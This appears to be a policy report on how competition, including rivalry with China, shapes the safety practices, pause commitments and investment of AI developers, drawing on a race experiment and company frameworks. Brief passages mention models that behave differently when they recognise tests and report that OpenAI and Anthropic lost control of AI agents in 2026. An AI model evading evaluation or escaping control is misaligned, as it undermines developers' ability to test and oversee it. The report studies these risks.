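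The researchers paired each participant with a stranger and told them they represented rival companies. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

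A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. The table shows a player's average earnings, in points, in a nine-round race under these rules.

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
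|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair that always played safe would have earned far more than a pair that never did. But playing unsafe in a single round was enough to take the whole prize from a safe rival, and it carried at most a 10% chance of a setback.

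Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The researchers had predicted more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

The rate was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum risk of 10%. However, the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in rates is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics.

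### Reacting to the rival

After their planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. In the simpler analyses, an opponent's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in response, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the analysis specified in advance, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds rose by only a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to opponents may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

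The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one full analysis and 27% in another. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant, and barely so. Among players who had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore offers tentative evidence that careful players become less careful as they fall behind, but not that trailing players are more reckless in general.

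The experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and also warn against treating links between successive rounds as causal. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas a real AI disaster could also harm the rival and the public. Companies also have far more than £2 at stake, and they have boards, regulators and reputations to consider. The instructions gave the competitor no nationality, so the experiment didn't test whether a foreign rival would provoke a stronger reaction. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, funded part of the work.

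### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

Company safety policies reflect developers' decisions more closely, although what a company promises may differ from what it does. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, made that promise depend on competitors.

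The new conditions apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay if competitors are close and at least one of them is careless.

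Anthropic's argument follows the logic of the race models. The company argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic earns money from new models, so it has an interest in an argument that frees it from a costly promise. It also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The new policy is therefore good evidence that the prospect of competition can weaken a developer's commitments, but it does not show that Anthropic released a model with fewer precautions because of a rival.

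Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee who pushed for the rewrite points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The rewrite therefore partly spelled out an existing condition.

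Anthropic has since softened the new wording a little. In April 2026, it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it said it would "strongly consider" doing so. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, and the clause about a significant lead remains in the July version.

The policy doesn't name any competitor or country. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on its closest rival, which is usually OpenAI or Google, since the best Chinese models are further behind. Chinese developers therefore rarely affect whether this condition is met. They matter more to the promise to match careful competitors, which requires evidence about every competitor. One Chinese company close to building a highly capable model, without published evidence that it was safe, would release Anthropic from the promise even if every American rival were careful.

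### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a similar exception. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

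This clause does not mention nationality either, but a Chinese developer could plausibly trigger it, even without being ahead of OpenAI, by releasing a powerful model with open weights, because users can try to remove the safeguards. The clause permits OpenAI to respond to such a release, but is not evidence that OpenAI has ever done so.

Some companies make a similar comparison in their ordinary risk assessments. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they judge a new model by its marginal risk, or how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This can be sensible when equally dangerous models are freely available, but it also makes each poorly protected release a reason to see the next one as less harmful. If every developer reasons this way, the total danger can keep rising even though no single release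 appears to add much.

Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds itself, it must publish how its capabilities and precautions compare with those of relevant competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. These rules may make it easier to see whether a Chinese or an American rival influenced a decision, although Anthropic can leave sensitive parts out of the published report.

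### After DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, offers a more direct test because it visibly alarmed the American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that his company would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. This is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese competitor affected an American company's plans, but it concerns timing, and a company can release a model earlier without testing it less. Not every release that followed was a reaction to R1. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but Altman had already announced its approximate release date before R1 appeared.

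There is also evidence of reduced testing, but it points mainly to competition between American companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some safety testers only days to examine new models, whereas earlier testers had months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals it named were Google, Meta and xAI. The shorter tests came after DeepSeek released R1, which may have added to the pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

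Other changes that year were toward more caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These steps show that a closer Chinese rival did not stop American companies from adding precautions, though they might have done even more without the competition. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some of their own work in 2026.

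Testing can also become less informative for reasons unrelated to competition. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a developer could spend more time on tests than before and still learn less about how its model will behave in use. A fair comparison of how careful developers were before and after R1 would need to cover the time, staff and access that testers had, as well as the number of problems they found.

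### What experts conclude

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest assessment of this evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel includes nominees from China. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies investing heavily in safety may fall behind those that prioritise speed, and that a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. They add that countries may likewise hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not doing the same.

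These conclusions are about what may happen. In its two paragraphs on the subject, the report does not name any company or country that has reduced its precautions because of a rival, or estimate how often this happens. It also finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks are rare, and one study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some and neglected others. Without better records of what developers do, nobody can reliably say how much competition changes their behavior.

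For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition leads to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continue as they are. More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would losses of more than $100 billion. The estimate for competition fell to between 5% and 10% if companies and governments took practical measures to reduce the risks.

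The figures show how worried these experts are, but they are not independent evidence that developers are cutting corners. Many of the experts presumably knew the race models and the companies' own warnings, so their estimates partly reflect those arguments. The survey also defined competition to include both AI developers and "state-like actors", so the 16.6% cannot be divided between worry about rivalry between companies such as OpenAI and Google and worry about rivalry between the US and China.

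### Do customers and courts reward care?

Competition can also give developers reasons to be careful. Businesses don't want software that leaks their data or makes expensive mistakes, and a developer with a reputation for reliability can charge more for its models. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and discourage people from adopting AI. People harmed by AI can sue under existing law, and some experts expect liability to play a key role in protecting them. A serious accident could also bring investigations and new regulation. If Chinese models are cheaper, American companies may have more reason to compete on reliability.

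These incentives work best when the harm falls on a customer who can identify its source. They are weaker when a model helps someone attack a third party, or when responsibility is spread among the developer, the company that built an application and the person who used it. The survey by Saeri and colleagues points to the same problem, since the experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Liability is also limited in a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Customers and courts therefore give developers a strong reason to prevent everyday failures but a much weaker one to prevent the rare disasters that the race models focus on.

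The experiment gives some idea of how people respond when they would bear the losses from an accident themselves. In a simulation, Fernández Domingos and Han found that always choosing unsafe development did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 90%, the most successful strategy was to begin safely and then copy the opponent. A high enough risk of personal loss should therefore make caution the better strategy, provided that the rival is cautious too. Participants responded to the risk much less than the simulation suggests they should have. They still chose unsafe development more than half the time when doing so in every round would have given the winner a 90% chance of losing everything. If companies behave at all similarly, fear of accidents will restrain them less than a calculation of their interests would predict.

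### Chinese pressure and American pressure

Most of the documented pressure on American developers could exist without China. Anthropic's condition about its lead depends mainly on American rivals, and the only rivals named in the report of shorter testing at OpenAI were American. Chinese competition is most evident in Altman's response to R1. Chinese open-weight models might also trigger the clauses about less careful competitors. Competition with China probably makes American developers less careful, but probably by less than their competition with one another does.

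In Gan's race model, a fourth company adds much less danger than a third, so if the first three are American, most of the danger is present before a Chinese company joins the race. But Gan treats all the companies as alike. An American developer might take more risks to beat a Chinese company than to beat Google, especially if the US government saw a Chinese victory as a disaster.

Comparing how developers respond to major Chinese and American releases would provide better evidence. If testing periods shortened more after Chinese releases than after American ones, that would suggest China adds a distinct pressure. To make this comparison possible, developers would have to publish when they began testing each model, when they had planned to release it and why any dates changed. The comparison would still miss pressure that reaches developers through investors or politicians, who might cite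 China as a reason to spend more on AI or to resist regulation.

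## Does fear of China bring more money into American AI, and does that add risk?

American politicians and executives regularly cite China as a reason to spend more on AI. If this argument increases spending, it could speed up development and leave less time for safety work, even at companies that never think about China. The argument has brought in some public money, mostly for defence. But private companies supply most of the capital, and they would probably spend nearly as much if China had no frontier developers.

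Fear of China can bring money into American AI in several ways. Congress can fund AI projects or buy AI for the armed forces. The government can lend to AI companies, buy their shares, or help them get permits and electricity for data centres. Private investors may also be more willing to fund AI if they think the government considers it too important to let fail.

### A proposed Manhattan Project, DeepSeek and Stargate

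The boldest proposal for public spending came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. The commission didn't say how much to invest. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Two years later, Congress had funded nothing on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

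DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. The next day at the White House, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. The money was to come from the companies and their backers, not the government. Stargate was not a response to the market's alarm, which came only on 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. It was hardly a response to R1 either, because builders had been working on its first site, in Texas, since 2024.

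The panic initially suggested that investment would fall, because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models cheaply. But the largest companies, including Microsoft and Meta, did not cut their plans after the crash. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and Meta had announced on 24 January a 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion.

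R1 had a clearer effect on political argument. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and many people urged the government to make sure the United States won the AI race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it and did so on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

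### What has the government paid for?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It contains more than 90 policy actions, but its help for data centres is mainly faster permits, which an accompanying executive order directed agencies to provide for large projects. This kind of help also predates the shock over DeepSeek's R1, since Biden had offered developers federal land a week before the model's release.

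Federal loans and share purchases have been modest by the industry's standards. In August 2025, the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants. That November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. A July 2025 tax law may have helped data centres more, because it lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. But it applies to almost every kind of business and has little to do with China.

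The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration set up in November 2025, is the closest thing to the commission's proposal. The Energy Department runs it, and officials have compared it with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research. Its grants pay for work on fusion, rare-earth metals and particle accelerators, according to Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. These grants total $434 million in the first year, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, and the four largest technology companies invest that much in less than five hours.

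FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion in all to Genesis, and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support. Yet both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work on Genesis. This suggests that fear of China doesn't easily persuade Congress to pay for AI, since this request should have been among the easier ones to grant.

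The Pentagon has asked for much more. Its 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon also wants about $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, up from $225 million a year earlier. However, Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* attributes the increase to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have overwhelmed expensive defences.

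Congress may not provide all of this. The administration wants $350 billion of its defence spending to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would buy less without that money. China is one of several countries that affect the defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names it alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats that justify more spending.

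The American response to Sputnik depended much more on public money than the response to R1. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund education in science and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in one year. The government had to pay because there was almost no private market for rockets, whereas technology companies were already investing heavily in AI before R1. Fear can also raise spending when it is mistaken. In the Sputnik years, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles.

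### Why are technology companies spending so much?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion of capital in 2025, largely in data centres and the chips inside them. The table shows their planned investment for 2026, in billions of dollars, as of three points in the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Plans as of | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
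|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | at least 140 (estimate) | at least 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The investment boom began before the DeepSeek shock. Google's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $53 billion in 2024. The companies mostly explain their investments by citing customer demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled at Google's cloud business and grew by 48% at Microsoft's. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' remarks on their results and found none from Amazon or Google.

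Customers' plans fit this explanation. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% of the companies expected to raise them. Shareholders were less enthusiastic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after it reported its results, and in a November survey only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to invest more. Shareholders evidently didn't think competition with China justified unlimited spending.

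Demand for cloud computing is not purely commercial, though. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of it partly with investors' money, and some of those investors may be counting on government support if things go wrong. Company accounts can't show how much of the investors' confidence comes from fear of China. Companies also invest to keep up with their American rivals.

An upper limit on the direct effect of public money is easier to estimate. The AI Arsenal request and the agencies' commitments to Genesis add up to about $35 billion, not all of which Congress has approved. This is less than 5% of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. Permits, lighter regulation and investors' confidence could matter more, but nobody appears to have measured their effect.

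Extra money can also buy only so much AI in the short run. Microsoft reduced its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. When companies can't get chips and buildings fast enough, more money partly raises prices, and faster permits and power connections may speed up AI more than a subsidy would.

### How much does China spend?

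The government plays a larger part in financing AI in China than in the United States, but China spends much less overall. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* relays a Bloomberg report that state planners want to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national network of data centres over five years. Government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money. That comes to about $59 billion a year, excluding spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

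*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that four large Chinese companies would invest about $102 billion in 2026 and five American ones about $764 billion. Adding a year of spending under the state plan brings the Chinese total to about a fifth of the American figure. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives a higher figure of $532 billion over five years for computing infrastructure. Even if none of that overlapped with company spending, the Chinese total would be little more than a quarter of the American one. These comparisons somewhat understate what China gets for its money, because labour and construction cost less there, but export controls restrict which chips it can buy.

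The gap in private investment is even wider. Heffernan reports $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, though the Chinese figure leaves out state investment funds. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, along with subsidised compute. But RAND finds that private companies drive most of China's AI growth and that the government allocates some chips wastefully.

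Americans have begun to cite these subsidies as a reason for support of their own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that state support lets leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. Their first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". American policy probably influences China's as well. Beijing's plan would require at least 80% of the technology in its data centres to come from domestic suppliers, which makes sense for a government that expects Washington to cut off its chip supply.

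### Who promoted the race in Washington?

American companies have used the Chinese threat to ask for money and favourable rules since at least 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history, drawing on a forthcoming academic paper. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The pitch apparently failed, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019.

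Companies selling to the military did better. Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also warned about China and proposed a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The companies profited from a policy they promoted, but the war in Ukraine and progress in AI gave the Pentagon other reasons to buy.

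Companies have also used China to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

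The threat from China can be used to justify opposite policies, and companies tend to choose the ones that suit them. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar investment in computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, which reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

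Transformer has its own interest in the subject because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this and includes the foundation among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy. Its evidence on lobbying is strong because much of it comes from public statements and contracts. Its evidence on how much extra money the lobbying produced is weaker, because the article doesn't compare what happened with what the government and investors would have done without it.

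### Is the threat real anyway?

Companies can profit from a warning that is true. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and uses DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. It also points out that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to have a system that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The two House committees describe a more immediate danger, reporting that attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

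None of this requires China to be racing towards superintelligence. Transformer doubts that it is, because China's current five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to general AI and the government has not tried to gather the country's compute into one project. Even if that is right, Chinese military AI and hacking tools could still do harm.

The threat justifies some kinds of spending better than others. A larger American data centre does not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model. Repairing vulnerable software, or testing Chinese models as soon as they appear, addresses the danger more directly and does little to speed up a race. Spending on more compute to train American models makes sense if the danger is that China will reach some capability first, and its value then depends on how large a lead it buys.

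### What does more money do to the risk?

Extra capital probably increases the risk, but fear of China accounts for a small part of it, so its effect is likely to be small too. The main reason to expect an increase is that more money speeds up development by buying more compute, which lets developers train larger models and run more experiments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger begins when capabilities grow beyond what safety research and institutions can handle. A company can double its chips much faster than a government can train inspectors or researchers can learn how a new kind of model fails.

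Safety research gets more money too if companies give it a fixed share of a growing budget. But the technology companies don't report safety spending separately in their financial results, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept up. More money also can't speed up some safety work, such as observing how customers use a model over several months.

The way companies raise the money could make them less patient, because they have to pay their creditors and suppliers whether or not the next model is safe to release. The Turkish financial site Hisse.net reports in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* that the four companies' investments consumed almost all the cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026. Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same period of 2025. Amazon, Google,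 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Google had also committed to buy $924 billion of goods and services.

Idle equipment is also expensive. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so a server that cost $1 million loses roughly $14,000 in value each month it sits unused. But a pause in training doesn't have to leave chips idle, because a company can use many of them to serve customers. While demand exceeds supply, that could raise its income for a time. Debt therefore puts more pressure on a company to release a finished product than to keep up the pace of research on the next one, at least until customers begin to leave for a better model.

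A longer American lead could offset some of this danger by giving developers time to be careful. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that having about 16 times as much training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. If every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount of time, one more doubling would lengthen the lead by a little over three months without distillation, or about seven weeks with it.

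Even that modest gain requires American compute to grow faster than Chinese compute. Estimates collected by Heffernan suggest that capital spending is growing by about 76% a year at the large American companies and more than 80% at the Chinese ones. The ratio of American to Chinese spending is therefore not widening, although the ratio of compute still could if Chinese companies can't buy good chips. Goldstein and Salib argue that investing more to win makes least sense when two countries are level, because each can match the other and neither gets ahead. They accept that this changes if AI begins to speed up its own development, because each advance would then be worth more to whichever country was already ahead. Someone who expects this soon has more reason to pay for a lead, but also more reason to fear that the spending will speed up development.

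## How do Chinese and American AI companies restrain themselves?

The benefit of a longer American lead depends partly on whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. On most points that outsiders can check, the best American companies are. They publish more about their precautions, test their models more thoroughly and sell models that are harder to misuse. But American companies differ more from one another than the average American company differs from the average Chinese one. And in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually get the highest safety ratings, both lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

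### Grades for nine companies

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, one of whom works in China, then graded nine companies in six domains. The overall score averages those grades on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table leaves out two of the domains, governance and existential safety.

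| Company | Overall score | Testing for risks | Safety framework | Current harms | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
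| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between those averages. No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping far more capable AI under control.

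Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, where they beat both Meta and xAI. Grades in that domain depend heavily on standard safety tests, which outsiders can run without a company's help. The Chinese companies' grades are much lower in the domains that depend on what a company writes about itself. Some of the gap therefore reflects what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai and every American company except xAI answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

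The index also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. The institute campaigns for a pause, which may incline it to judge every company harshly but gives it no obvious reason to favour one country. The institute briefed the graders on Chinese regulation so that they would not mark companies down merely for working under a different system. The briefing may have helped the Chinese companies, because the index attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to voluntary action by the companies.

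### Frameworks and joint promises

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and explains how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. All five American companies in the index have published one, and none of the Chinese companies has.

The American frameworks vary in quality. The graders thought Anthropic's was the most detailed, because it defines tiers of risk, names an officer responsible for them and provides for outside reviews. OpenAI's lets the company's leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's doesn't make clear who could stop a release over senior executives' objections, and xAI's names nobody with the authority to decide. Few of the frameworks set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company ought to act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta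 have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Chinese companies have mostly made their promises jointly. In December 2024, 17 of them endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the commitments. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be open about the models' limitations. One of the index's graders dismissed signatures on commitments of this kind as "generic and used only as a reference".

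The commitments that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 encourage each company to identify red lines in advance and plan what it would do if a model crossed them. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed, but only one Chinese frontier company, Zhipu (Z.ai), had done so by January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two years after Seoul, Zhipu still had not published a framework. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments that year.

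The most developed Chinese framework comes from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory also published results from its own risk evaluations. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no obligation to do the same.

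As AI agents spread, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and the industry alliance runs security tests with cloud providers. ByteDance created a department for "AI data and safety" in 2026 and gave it the same rank as its main product divisions. However, most of the department's work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, cleaning and generating training data. The department also grew out of a data team, so its name is weak evidence of new precautions.

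### Testing before release

According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic gives no equivalent count for American developers, and it competes with the companies it criticises. The count also covers only what companies publish, so some of the other ten may have tested their models privately. But the 2026 index supports Anthropic's account, since it gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment.

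The leading American developers document their tests in some detail. They examine versions of their models that have not learned to refuse requests, to see what someone who got past the safeguards could do. They also hire outside testers and pay people who report weaknesses. But none of the nine companies in the index ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model it examined. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Almost no company had an independent expert check its own evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. An agent that misbehaves inside the company could do harm during that period.

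China has outside evaluation too, but it puts less public pressure on individual companies. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results don't name the model. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but customers can't avoid the worst performers without knowing which they are. In November 2025 CAICT published its full results on the security of coding models for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

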